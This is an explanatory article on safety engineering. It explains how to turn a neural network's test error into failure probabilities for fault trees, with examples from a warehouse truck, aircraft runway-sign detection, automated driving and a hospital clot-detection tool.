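# Using held-out test error as a failure probability in fault trees

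## What a fault tree asks for and what a test score measures

A fault tree is a diagram that shows which combinations of lower-level events, joined by AND and OR gates, lead to one unwanted event, such as a collision or an explosion. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study the launch control system of a US missile, and safety analysts now use it in aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power and the chemical industry. An analyst who has a probability for every event at the base of the tree can calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

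The failure probabilities of valves and relays come from records of past failures. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting many internal numbers to example data, and a new one has no such records. Analysts therefore often use its error rate on data kept out of its training, so a network that got 98% of its test images right goes into the tree with a failure probability of 0.02. Whether 0.02 is the right value depends on what the gates do with a probability and on what the test measured.

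### A tree with three basic events

A driverless warehouse truck might have two obstacle detectors, a camera with a neural network and a laser scanner, and a signal from either one applies the brakes. The unwanted system-level event at the top of its fault tree, called the top event, is that the truck hits an obstacle in its path. This can happen if the brakes fail or if both detectors miss the obstacle.

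```
Truck hits an obstacle in its path
└── OR
    ├── AND
    │   ├── A: the network misses the obstacle   0.02
    │   └── B: the scanner misses the obstacle   0.001
    └── C: the brakes fail                       0.00001
```

A, B and C are basic events, meaning the analyst gives each a probability and does not break it down further. These probabilities are invented, and each is per demand. A demand is one occasion on which the component must respond correctly, here one obstacle.

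The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's manual on the method, give its probability as

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability that the scanner misses an obstacle given that the network has missed it. If the two failures are independent, a miss by the network carries no information about the scanner, P(B | A) is simply P(B), and the gate's output has probability 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002.

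The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input occurs. With two inputs, its probability is the sum of the input probabilities minus the probability that both occur, because the sum counts those cases twice. If C is independent of the other two events, the overlap is 0.00002 × 0.00001, or two in ten billion, so the probability of the top event is about 0.00003, or three collisions per 100,000 obstacles.

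This calculation assumes independence at both gates. At the OR gate, the analyst can avoid the assumption by adding the probabilities without subtracting the overlap, since the sum is never less than the true value. At the AND gate, a wrong assumption of independence can make the system look safer than it is. Suppose the network misses every obstacle that the scanner misses, perhaps because both do badly with glass. Then the AND gate's output is as probable as a scanner miss, 0.001, and the probability of the top event rises to 0.00101, about 34 times the first answer.

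A cut set is a set of basic events that together bring about the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is needed. The truck has two minimal cut sets, {A, B} and {C}. Fault tree software usually multiplies the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adds up the products. Stamatelatos and colleagues estimate that this shortcut is off by 10% or less when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1. Most hardware has failure probabilities far below that, but a network on a hard task may not. For two independent events of probability 0.3 under an OR gate, the shortcut gives 0.6, while the true probability is 0.51. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) gives a tighter bound, which is one minus the product of the probabilities that each minimal cut set does not occur. For these two events, it gives exactly 0.51.

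The truck example also shows how much the result depends on the network's failure probability. If the network misses one obstacle in five, A is 0.2 and the top event has probability 0.00021, seven times the first estimate. Without the scanner, A sits directly under the OR gate. Even with the original value of A, the truck then hits about one obstacle in 50, and brake failures add very little to the total.

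### Why hardware has failure rates and software, in aviation, does not

Hardware parts fail through physical processes, and nobody can predict when a given part will fail. Over many copies and many hours, however, failures occur at a steady frequency, called the failure rate. Analysts usually treat this rate as constant, which assumes that the manufacturer has weeded out early defects and that wear has not yet set in. With a rate λ and an exposure time t, the probability of failure is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when that product is small. For example, NASA's Space Shuttle data include a safety seal with a leakage rate of 0.0000255 per hour, which gives a leakage probability of about 0.0055 over a 217.5-hour mission.

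Some basic events have no natural rate per hour. A relief valve either lifts when the pressure rises or it doesn't, so the useful number is its probability of failure per demand. A network resembles the relief valve in this respect, since it does not age between one image and the next. Jahanian classifies such events under a "fixed probability" model and notes that they have no frequency, so a tree calculated in failures per hour also needs the number of demands per hour.

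Stamatelatos and colleagues say that failure data must match the component's actual use and surroundings. They rank mission data on the component itself first, followed by mission data on a similar component, life tests, and standard handbooks. By that ranking, a network's test score would come third at best.

Conventional software has no failure rate in this sense. A programming mistake is present in every copy from the start and shows up whenever the triggering input occurs. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) excluded software from its probability calculations because, according to its guidance to airliner manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), "it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after development and testing.

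The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced that guidance, keeps the distinction by defining an error in requirements, design or implementation as a possible cause of failure, but not a failure itself. Its numerical limits apply only to contributors that are "statistically controllable". Manufacturers cannot test complex functions exhaustively, so they rely on development assurance, a set of planned checks meant to find and correct errors. These checks are stricter where a malfunction would do more damage. The safety analysis therefore covers software but leaves it out of the probability calculation.

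A network is harder to fit into this arrangement. Programmers repair each error they find in conventional software, so the errors that remain are unknown. A network still makes errors on held-out images when development ends, and anyone can count them. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, draws a fault tree for an aircraft system that recognises runway signs. He leaves out the logic errors of the conventional software, as usual, but includes a basic event for the network's malfunction, which he calls a departure from conventional practice.

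His tree starts from a tolerable probability for the top event and works down to a requirement on the network. He declines to use the same model to verify that a finished network meets that requirement. An analyst who enters a measured test error works up from the score to the top event, and has to show that the score estimates the quantity the tree requires.

### Accuracy, test error and the three kinds of data

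Developers divide their labelled data, meaning inputs paired with the correct answers, into three parts. They use the training data to adjust the network's internal numbers. They keep the validation set out of training but use it to tune the network or choose among versions of it. The held-out test set plays no part in training, tuning or selection. Accuracy is the share of held-out inputs on which the network is right, and test error is the share on which it is wrong. A network that is wrong on 200 of 10,000 held-out images has a test error of 0.02.

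The split between validation and test matters because picking the version with the lowest validation error favors versions that were lucky on that set. Suppose twenty versions of a network each have a true error of 2% and make unrelated mistakes. On a validation set of 1,000 images, each should be wrong about 20 times, but the best of the twenty will typically be wrong only about 12 times. The developers pick that version and see an error of 1.2%, though its true error is still 2%. Real versions of one network share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but the chosen version's validation error still tends to be too low.

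### How a fixed function can fail at random

A trained network that does not go on learning always gives the same output for the same image, so if it is wrong on an image once, it is wrong on that image every time. A valve, by contrast, may stick on one demand in a thousand. The network can still have a failure probability, because nobody knows in advance which images will arrive.

Pai turns this into a definition. Let p(x) be the probability that input x arrives, and let e(x) be 1 if the network is wrong on x and 0 if it is right. Then

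P(failure) = Σ e(x) · p(x)

with the sum running over all possible inputs. In words: add up the probabilities of the inputs that the network gets wrong. For inputs that vary continuously an integral replaces the sum.

To illustrate the sum, suppose that only four images could reach the truck's camera and that the same network runs in two warehouses.

| Image | Network | Share of demands, warehouse 1 | Share of demands, warehouse 2 |
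|---|---|---|---|
| Pallet | right | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Person standing | right | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Forklift | right | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Person crouching | wrong | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The same network has a failure probability of 0.02 in the first warehouse and 0.10 in the second. The probability depends on both the network and the warehouse, as a seal's failure rate depends on the heat and vibration around it. A test set with one copy of each image would give a test error of 0.25, which matches neither warehouse.

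This probability is a long-run average and does not show whether failures cluster. If one truck fails to detect a mechanic crouching in the aisle, every other truck that passes will too, since they all run the same function. The definition also fits a conventional program, which is a fixed function that gets some inputs wrong. The FAA's 1988 objection was about measurement. A program whose known errors have all been repaired may fail so rarely that no feasible test would reveal a failure, whereas an error rate of 2% shows up within a few hundred images.

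### From failure probability to test error

In machine learning, a network's generalisation error measures how badly it does on inputs it has not seen. It is the expected loss over the distribution of inputs and correct answers, where the loss scores each output with a number. Zero-one loss gives a wrong output 1 and a right one 0. Pai proves that under this loss, the generalisation error of a binary classifier, a network that chooses between two answers, equals its failure probability.

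The expected value is the sum of the scores for every pair of an input and a correct answer, weighted by the probability of the pair. Each input has one correct answer, so the score depends only on the input. Summing the probabilities over the answers first therefore leaves the sum of e(x) · p(x) from the definition, where p(x) is the probability of the input alone. The proof doesn't depend on there being only two answers, so the result also holds for networks that sort inputs into many classes. It does not carry over to other losses. The graded loss that developers usually minimise in training can fall while the number of wrong outputs stays the same, and its value is not a probability.

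Nobody can calculate the generalisation error directly, because nobody has the full distribution of inputs. Test error stands in for it. If each test image arrives with the same probability as it would in use, each has a chance of being wrong equal to the failure probability, and the share of wrong images will on average equal it too. For the test error to estimate the probability of a particular basic event, five conditions have to hold:

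1. The test inputs follow the same distribution as the demands in the field (the conditions in which the system is actually used), so that each kind of input is as common in the test as it is there.
2. The test inputs are independent samples, unlike successive frames of one video, which largely repeat each other.
3. The labels are correct, since a wrong label can turn a right output into an apparent error or hide a real one.
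4. The test counts the kind of error that the basic event names, which for event A means missed obstacles as a share of the images that contain one, with false alarms in empty aisles left out.
5. The developers have not used the test data to tune the network or to choose between versions of it.

Pai concedes that the second condition does not hold for his own runway camera, whose images arrive as a sequence, and he warns that the distribution of inputs may drift over the years. When samples resemble each other, the test error is still correct on average but less certain than the number of images suggests, and adding independent images fixes this. But if the images come from a different warehouse than the one where the system will be used, adding more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong error rate.

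## Choosing the failure event and its unit

In the warehouse truck's fault tree, event A is "the network misses the obstacle". This definition is too vague for counting failures in test results. The network might report a pallet four metres further away than it is, report it half a second too late to brake, or miss it in one image and find it in the next. The analyst has to decide which outputs count as failures and in which situations, and then whether the probability is per image, per obstacle or per hour of driving.

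### Which output, in which situation

A detector can make a dangerous situation look safe even when it detects every object. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), a study of the mean time between failures of automated cars, puts undetected objects in the same class as objects that are closer or slower than the system reports. It counts an error as safety-relevant only if the error changes the car's decision about emergency braking. When one car follows another, a failure of this class means that the reported distance is above the safe following distance while the true distance is below it. If the safe distance is 50 metres, reporting a car at 80 metres when it is at 60 is a harmless 20-metre error. Reporting it at 55 metres when it is at 45 is a failure, although the error is only 10 metres.

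A narrower definition of failure can greatly reduce the count. Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars, a published detector for laser-scanner data that finds around 90% of objects, on 25,200 recorded frames. Only 17 frames contained a miss that could have led to a severe collision, even under the worst-case assumption that the vehicle ahead was standing still and the automated car was driving at the speed limit. The test error is a miss rate of about 0.1 per object, while the rate of safety-relevant failures is about 0.0007 per frame. These rates have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable, but most of the detector's misses clearly had no bearing on a severe collision.

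An output can also fail by being late. In the fault tree in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023), an emergency stop can be missed because the classifier gives the wrong answer or because it overruns its deadline. In both cases, a second detector, which looks for unfamiliar inputs, must also fail to override the classifier. An ordinary accuracy test scores every output, however long it takes, so its error rate covers only wrong answers. Measuring how often outputs are late requires a timing test on the hardware that the system will use.

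The definition of the failure event should also include the operating situation. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) estimates how often a network fails to find the runway in camera images during approach, because the system is active only then. It gives more weight to positions closer to the runway, where the aircraft is more likely to need a detection. Applying the result to a whole flight would wrongly include hours of cruise, when the network is inactive.

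Pai similarly limits his runway-sign event to taxiing with a sign present, a working camera, and nothing else in the scene that could be mistaken for the sign. Random hardware failures have their own basic event in his tree, so one accident isn't counted twice.

### Per demand and per hour

A test gives a share of inputs, while safety limits often come per hour. The conversion is

failures per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure per demand

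If the truck meets 20 obstacles an hour and the network misses 2% of them, it misses 0.4 obstacles an hour on average. This frequency differs from the probability of at least one miss in an hour, which is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33. For rare events the difference is negligible. The truck's collision probability of 0.00003 per obstacle gives 0.0006 per hour by either method, or one collision in roughly 1,700 hours. In a warehouse with two obstacles an hour, the same truck would have one collision in about 17,000 hours.

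The conversion to hourly figures should come after the gates. If the analyst first converts the two detectors' miss probabilities, to 0.4 for the network and 0.02 for the scanner, and then multiplies them at the AND gate, the result is 0.008 per hour. The correct figure is 20 × 0.00002, or 0.0004 per hour, so this result is 20 times too high. It includes cases where the network misses one obstacle and the scanner misses a different one later in the hour, a combination that causes no harm.

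A camera adds another step because it takes many images of each obstacle. The test error is usually per image, but the event in the tree is per obstacle, and the relation between them depends on the rule that combines the images. That rule can change the failure probability far more than any conversion between demands and hours.

### Twelve images of one runway sign

Pai adapts his example from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). A camera on a taxiing aircraft films the scene ahead, a network looks for no-entry signs in each image, and the system alerts the crew when it confirms a sign. The alert is an additional safeguard because the pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so Dmitriev and colleagues rated its loss or malfunction as minor. FAA guidance allows one occurrence in 1,000 flight hours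 for that class.

Their fault tree allots 4 in 10,000 per flight to signs the network fails to detect. They assume two signs per flight, so the target is 2 in 10,000 per sign. Pai gives this target per taxi operation, which is consistent with two signs per flight if the aircraft meets one on its way to the runway and one on its way back. With their average flight of four hours, 4 in 10,000 per flight comes to 1 in 10,000 per flight hour, a tenth of the limit for the whole alert.

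The number of images depends on the time available to detect the sign. At 30 knots the aircraft covers 15.4 metres a second. A pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. If the system works from 85 metres away, it has about 19 metres in which to detect the sign, and the aircraft covers that distance in 1.2 seconds. The network in the example gets 12 images, which implies about ten a second.

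The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. Pai treats the images as independent trials with the same miss probability p, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images fail. Pai requires the network to have a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image. With p = 0.1, the term for exactly 7 failures is 792 × 0.0000001 × 0.59, or about 0.000047, and the remaining terms bring the total to 0.00005, a quarter of the target. A miss rate of 0.124 would still meet the target, and he uses the margin between 0.1 and 0.124 to work out how many test images he needs.

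If the failures are independent, a system whose network fails on one image in ten misses one sign in 20,000. Putting the per-image error of 0.1 directly into the fault tree would overstate the system's failure probability by a factor of 2,000.

Pai also corrects the earlier study by Dmitriev and colleagues, which treated a missing alert as loss of the alert function. He separates the two because an alert can fail to appear while the braking system and the cockpit warning system are both working. His tree has two forms of malfunction, a missing alert and an alert when no sign is there. His numerical requirements cover only the missing alert, and he says that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic.

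Pai also corrects the arithmetic. The earlier study used a Poisson distribution, a formula for counts of rare events, and arrived at a tolerable miss rate of 0.19 per image with at least 5 detections out of 12. Pai finds little justification for either choice. Under the binomial formula, the probability of fewer than 5 detections at that miss rate is about 4 in 10,000, twice the target.

### When successive images fail together

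The factor of 2,000 holds only if errors on the twelve images are independent. The images come from one camera on one aircraft within about a second, and each shows the same sign from 1.5 metres nearer than the last. If low sun washes out the sign in one image, it probably does so in the next.

In the extreme case, the network is either right on all twelve images of a sign or wrong on all twelve. The miss rate per image is still 0.1, but the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target, and changing the number of required detections would not help. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the network misses one sign in a hundred on all twelve images and makes independent errors on the rest.

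| Pattern of misses | Miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from image to image | 0.1 | 0.00005 | a quarter |
| One sign in 100 missed on every image, the rest independent | 0.1 | 0.01 | 50 times |
| All twelve images right or wrong together | 0.1 | 0.1 | 500 times |

Even much rarer clusters matter. If the network fails on every image of one sign in 5,000, those signs alone use up the whole target, but they raise the miss rate per image by less than 0.0002, too little to notice in a measured rate of 0.1.

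Whether errors are isolated or come in runs depends on why the network errs. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) distinguish two situations in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by the European Union's aviation safety agency and the Swiss company Daedalean. In the first, the error is an isolated quirk of the network, and changing a single pixel would correct it. The next frame is slightly different, so it is no more likely than usual to produce an error. In the second, the aircraft is in conditions that the training data covered thinly or that make the task harder. The next frame comes from the same conditions, so errors come in runs. The report recommends measuring the average error separately on parts of the input space, so that a good overall average cannot hide a weak region.

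It is common to assume that a detector's errors in successive frames are independent. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* does so and notes that other work has done the same. Si, Krini and colleagues make this assumption for pedestrian detection in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*. They take a detector with a score of 90.2% and propose a vote over three frames, in which two detections are enough. If the frames are independent, the score rises to 0.902³ + 3 × 0.902² × 0.098, or 97.3%. If the frames fail together, it stays at 90.2%. They quote a speed of 65.8 frames a second for a version of this detector with smaller images. At that speed, three frames take less than a twentieth of a second, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 60 centimetres, so the three views of the pedestrian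 are nearly the same.

The starting number, 90.2%, is an average precision, which averages precision (the share of reported detections that are right) over the range of recall levels. The voting formula requires the probability of detecting a given pedestrian, which average precision does not measure.

### Setting a requirement and checking it

Pai admits that his images are not independent but defends the binomial model, arguing that he uses it only to set requirements. The finished system must pass tests on real, correlated image sequences. The requirements for those tests include both the miss rate per image and the probability of missing a sign per taxi operation. He also argues that random errors lie between a best case, in which the network is consistently right, and a worst case, in which it is consistently wrong.

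The defence works for the requirement on whole signs, because a developer who shows on real approaches to real signs that the system misses fewer than 2 in 10,000 has met the target however the misses cluster. It works less well for the requirement on single images. Pai writes that the requirements meet the target "by construction", but a network with a miss rate of 0.1 satisfies the per-image requirement in every row of the table and meets the target only in the first. The per-image requirement isn't strictly necessary either, since a network that missed exactly six images of every sign would have a miss rate of 0.5 and would never miss a sign.

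To estimate the probability of the basic event in a fault tree, the analyst should replay complete approaches, apply the 6-of-12 rule to each, and count missed signs. Twelve images of one sign then count as one trial, so a large collection of images may contain rather few trials. Pai rules out putting a measured recall of 0.9 through the binomial formula and entering the result, 0.00005, as the probability of the basic event.

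### Allocated budgets that look like measurements

Pai's 2 in 10,000 is a budget, a share of the tolerable risk that the analyst assigns to one component. It is a target for the network rather than a result from testing one. In a finished fault tree, budgets and measurements look the same because both are numbers beside basic events.

In *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai and Kantarci (2025) use a fault tree whose top event is a collision of an automated car. They cap the collision rate at 100 FIT (failures in time, or failures per billion hours). The cap is the target that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, sets for random hardware failures. They acknowledge this origin and apply the target "notionally" to hardware and software together. They then assign failure rates to the basic events at random, keeping the total at 100 FIT.

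They convert the rates into probabilities over 10,000 hours of operation with the usual hardware formula, so a rate of 100 per billion hours gives a collision probability of 0.001. They also turn the tree into a Bayesian network, a model of conditional probabilities that allows updating on evidence, repeat the calculation over ten times, and report average rates with 95% confidence intervals. Perception is the largest contributor, with 46.06 of the 100, followed by external factors such as weather and cyberattacks (18.93), decision-making (18.85) and motion control (16.16).

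These figures mostly reflect the shape of the tree, so they don't show that perception causes almost half of all collisions. The tree contains 18 basic events that can each cause a collision alone, and eight of these belong to perception. An even split of 100 over 18 events would give perception 44.4, and random assignment gave it 46.06. Motion control would probably have come first if the analysts had drawn it as eight events and perception as three. The confidence intervals measure the spread between repetitions of the calculation, not how often cars fail.

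The event for failing to detect an existing object has an allowed rate of 6.46 per billion hours. If the car meets just one object per hour to which it must respond, this allows one miss in about 155 million demands. At the same demand rate, a test error of 0.02 means 0.02 misses an hour, about three million times the allowed rate. Replacing this one rate with the measured error would therefore drastically change the result for the top event. The mismatch shows that "failure to detect existing objects" needs a much tighter definition before it can be compared with a test result. It doesn't show that such cars crash every 50 hours, because many misses last a fraction of a second and another sensor may cover them.

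The same tree also has separate events for misclassification, low confidence scores, edge cases and weather. A pedestrian the network misses in fog could fall under several of them. This overlap is acceptable in a budget, which only divides up a total, but a tester would have no rule for assigning each observed miss to a single event.

### From a tolerable accident rate to a tolerable error rate

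Oboril and colleagues also work down from a target, but they use driving data to connect it with the perception system. In 2019, German motorways had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres, or about one per 130,000 hours of driving at an average of 100 kilometres an hour. They want an automated car to be 10 to 100 times better than a human driver, and they set the target at one collision per 1 million or 10 million hours.

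A perception error causes a collision only if it occurs in a dangerous situation. They treat errors and situations as independent, so

collisions per hour = severe perception misses per hour × share of time in a dangerous situation

The share of time a car spends in dangerous situations comes from HighD, 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. A situation counts as dangerous when the vehicle ahead is braking, or when the car would reach a vehicle ahead within five seconds.

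| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |

The products add up to 0.199, so about one severe miss in five would lead to a collision. For one collision in a million hours, the perception system may therefore make 0.000001 / 0.199 severe misses per hour, or about one in 200,000 hours. This is again a budget, but it rests on observed traffic, and an analyst can recalculate it for a different road. However, the recordings show human drivers, and an automated car that keeps longer distances would meet fewer dangerous situations. The distribution of speeds also kept changing as recordings were added, which suggests that 150 hours were too few. The calculation also assumes independence, which would fail if, for instance,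 the detector did worse in dense traffic.

The same model can also estimate a collision rate from test results, and the estimate again depends on the choice of unit. Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars on 1.4 hours of driving and found severe misses in 17 frames. They counted this as 12.1 misses an hour, then multiplied by the share of dangerous situations to get one severe collision every 0.4 hours. They chose this academic detector only to demonstrate the method, and expect a real car with several kinds of sensor to do much better.

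The 17 frames came from three misses, each lasting several frames. Counting misses instead of frames gives 2.1 an hour and one collision every 2.3 hours, nearly six times the interval calculated from frames. The figure of 12.1 missed frames an hour also depends on the recording speed, which was five frames a second. At ten frames a second, the same three misses would have filled about 34 frames, and the calculated collision rate would have doubled with no change in the driving or the detector.

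They acknowledge the problem with an example in which a run of 1,000 frames has an error rate of 0.5 whether it contains one miss lasting 500 frames or 100 misses lasting five frames each. At five frames a second, the car fails to detect an object for 100 seconds in the first case and for one second at a time in the second. The analyst would do better to define the basic event as a miss that lasts too long for the car to brake in time, and to count each such miss once.

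## Separating error rates by class and by rare case

Even with the right event and the right unit, a test error can be the wrong number because it combines different kinds of errors. Suppose the truck's network is wrong on 200 of 10,000 test images, and 500 of the images contain an obstacle. The miss rate is 0 if all 200 errors are false alarms in empty aisles, and 200 out of 500, or 0.4, if they are all missed obstacles. Using 0.4 instead of 0.02 in the truck's fault tree raises the collision probability about 14-fold, from 0.00003 to 0.00041 per obstacle.

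### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that counts test cases by their true class and by the class the network assigned. For a detector, it has four cells: targets found, targets missed, false alarms, and correct all-clears. The miss rate is the number of missed targets divided by the number of cases that contain a target. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases that don't.

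Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write accuracy as an average weighted by prevalence, the share of cases with the target present. The same identity for the test error is

test error = prevalence × miss rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

When the target is rare, the miss rate has almost no weight in the test error, which stays close to the false alarm rate. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 10,000 cases, of which 100 contain the target. A rule that always answers "no" misses all 100 but has an accuracy of 99.0%. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 and raises 495 false alarms has an accuracy of only 94.9%. An analyst who used one minus accuracy as the failure probability would assign 0.01 to the rule and 0.051 to the screening model, although their miss rates are 1 and 0.2.

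One minus accuracy equals the miss rate only if the false alarm rate is the same, in which case prevalence doesn't matter.

With more than two classes, the confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each reported class. In a second example from Baygin and colleagues, a test set has 800 cases of one class, 150 of another and 50 of a third. The accuracy is 89%, but recall averages 69% across the three classes. The average miss rate is therefore 31%, nearly three times the test error of 11%. The reported class also matters, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist will probably still brake, while one that mistakes the pedestrian for a shadow will not.

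### A clot detector in a Dublin hospital

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. These clots sometimes appear on CT scans ordered for another reason, and radiologists often overlook them because they are looking for something else. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) studied a commercial tool that screens such scans at a large Dublin hospital and alerts a trainee radiologist to possible clots. The tool analysed 4,344 of these scans between September and December 2023.

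| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot | 21 | 11 | 32 |
| No clot | 6 | 4,306 | 4,312 |
| Total | 27 | 4,317 | 4,344 |

The tool was wrong on 17 scans, so its accuracy is 99.6% and its test error is 0.0039. Its miss rate is 11 out of 32, or 34%. A program that never raised an alert would have been 99.3% accurate.

In a fault tree, the event "a scan shows a clot and the tool raises no alert" is the output of an AND gate with two inputs, "clot present" and "tool misses the clot". The probability of the first input is 32/4,344, or 0.74%. If the analyst enters one minus accuracy for the second, the gate gives 0.0074 × 0.0039, or about 3 in 100,000 scans. Entering the miss rate instead gives 0.0074 × 0.34, or 2.5 in 1,000, which is the frequency the hospital observed (11 in 4,344). The result based on accuracy is too low by a factor of 88.

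The mistake is counting the rarity of clots twice. One minus accuracy is the tool's errors divided by all scans, so it is small largely because few scans have a clot. The AND gate then multiplies it by the probability of a clot, making it smaller still. Without the gate, 0.0039 would have overestimated missed clots per scan by a factor of only about 1.5, because it also includes the six false alarms.

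Two other common scores cause similar trouble. The negative predictive value is the share of all-clears that are right. One minus this value is the probability that a scan without an alert has a clot, here 11/4,317, or 0.0025. This probability also depends on how rare clots are, so it doesn't belong under an AND gate with "clot present". Balanced accuracy, the average of the two classes' accuracies, corrects for rarity but still mixes the two kinds of error. One minus balanced accuracy is 0.17 here, half the miss rate, because it averages the miss rate with a false alarm rate near zero.

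Accuracy can even rise while a detector misses a larger share of the cases it is meant to find. *Efficacy of an Automated Pulmonary Embolism (PE) Detection Algorithm* (Troutt, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) tested another company's clot detector on 193 chest scans. On the 130 scans that doctors had ordered to look for a clot, its accuracy was 90.0% and it missed 7 of 15 clots. On the 63 routine scans, its accuracy was 90.5% and it missed 6 of 7.

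### Scans the tool never analysed

The Dublin hospital took 5,523 eligible scans in those four months, and the tool produced no result for 1,179 of them, or 21.3%. Three of those 1,179 scans showed a clot. O'Herlihy and colleagues count these three as misses, which raises the end-to-end miss rate to 14 out of 35, or 40%.

A scan that never reaches the network has no place in the network's confusion matrix, so it needs a basic event of its own:

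```
Eligible scan has a clot and nobody gets an alert
└── AND
    ├── Clot present                      35 of 5,523   0.0063
    └── OR
        ├── Tool did not analyse scan     3 of 35       0.086
        └── Tool analysed scan, missed    11 of 35      0.314
```

The two events under the OR gate cannot both happen to one scan, so the gate's probability is exactly their sum, 0.40, and the top event has a probability of 0.0025 per scan.

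The gate's input for unanalysed scans should be their share of the scans with a clot. Using their share of all scans, 21.3%, and applying the 34% miss rate to the rest gives an end-to-end miss rate of 48%. The true rate is lower because clots were rarer on the unanalysed scans (3 in 1,179) than on the analysed ones (32 in 4,344). About half of the unanalysed scans, including all three with a clot, were angiograms (scans of blood vessels) of the heart or of the aortic arch and neck, which the hospital's system did not at first send to the tool.

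The hospital corrected that fault near the end of the study. An analyst who models two separate events can lower the probability of the first and leave the second unchanged, but would have to measure a combined figure of 40% again. The 0.086 may not fall to zero, because O'Herlihy and colleagues could not find out why the tool had skipped the other types of scan.

*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* makes the same distinction for missed deadlines. In its fault tree, a false negative is one of five mutually exclusive outcomes of running the classifier, so its probability already includes the presence of a hazard. A deadline can be missed whether or not a hazard is present, so the tree joins the missed deadline to a separate event, "hazard present", through an AND gate.

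### What the Dublin counts can support

The 34% miss rate is based on 32 clots, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 52%. A more serious limit is that O'Herlihy and colleagues took the radiologists' reports as the truth without rereading all the images, so a clot that both the tool and the radiologist missed counts as a clean scan. The radiologists also saw the tool's alerts, which made them more likely to report the clots it found than the ones it missed. Both effects make the measured miss rate too low.

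In an earlier study, *Incidental pulmonary embolism in patients with cancer*, Wiklund, Medson and Elf (2022) reread 1,892 scans from a Swedish hospital and ran them through a detector from the same company. They found clots on 75 scans, but the original reports mentioned only 16 of them. The detector found 68, and the seven it missed were all unreported, so a comparison with the reports would have given a miss rate of zero instead of 9%. Even 9% may be too low, because nobody rechecked the scans on which both the first reader and the detector had found nothing.

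The reports also limit which fault trees the Dublin data can be used for. A patient goes untreated if the tool and the radiologist both miss the clot. Radiologists reported every clot in the study, so the data contain no case of both missing one and can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

### One basic event for each hazardous error

The Dublin example suggests a general procedure:

1. List every kind of wrong output in the confusion matrix, and add the cases with no output at all.
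2. Decide which top event each one can cause. A missed clot can leave a patient untreated, while a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary scan or drug, so they usually belong in different trees.
3. Leave out the errors that cause no harm in any tree.
4. Give each remaining error its own basic event, with a rate measured only on cases where that error is possible. Enter the frequency of those cases as a separate event under an AND gate.
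5. Split an event further by subtype or condition if the rates differ and the difference can change the result.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure for separating perception error rates in automated cars. It defines a hazardous misperception pattern as a driving situation combined with the perception errors that would lead to a crash in it. For a car waiting to turn left, the errors are failing to detect an oncoming vehicle or misjudging its position or speed. The analyst sets separate limits on how often the situation arises, how often the errors occur and how often the combination ends in a crash. The analyst then breaks down the error rate by conditions that affect only perception, each with its own frequency. Misses within 20 metres of the car can have a different rate from misses far away, many of which are harmless. The method depends on a complete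 list of hazardous patterns, because the calculated crash probability leaves out any that the analyst overlooked.

The fifth step needs care, because splitting the error rate can leave the top event's probability unchanged. O'Herlihy and colleagues divide the clots by contrast phase, the time between the injection of the dye and the scan. The tool missed 2 of 7 clots in the early arterial phase, 2 of 9 in the late arterial phase and 7 of 16 in the venous phase. Entering the three groups separately and adding the results still gives 11 missed clots in 4,344 scans.

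The split does matter if the probability of another event under the same AND gate also varies with the condition. Suppose that 1% of the truck's obstacles are glass. The network misses half of these and 1.5% of the others, and the scanner misses 5% of the glass and 0.05% of the others. The overall miss rates are still about 0.02 and 0.001, and their product is 0.00002. If the two detectors err independently on any given kind of obstacle, glass contributes 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.00025, and the other obstacles contribute 0.000007. The total is 13 times the unsplit answer.

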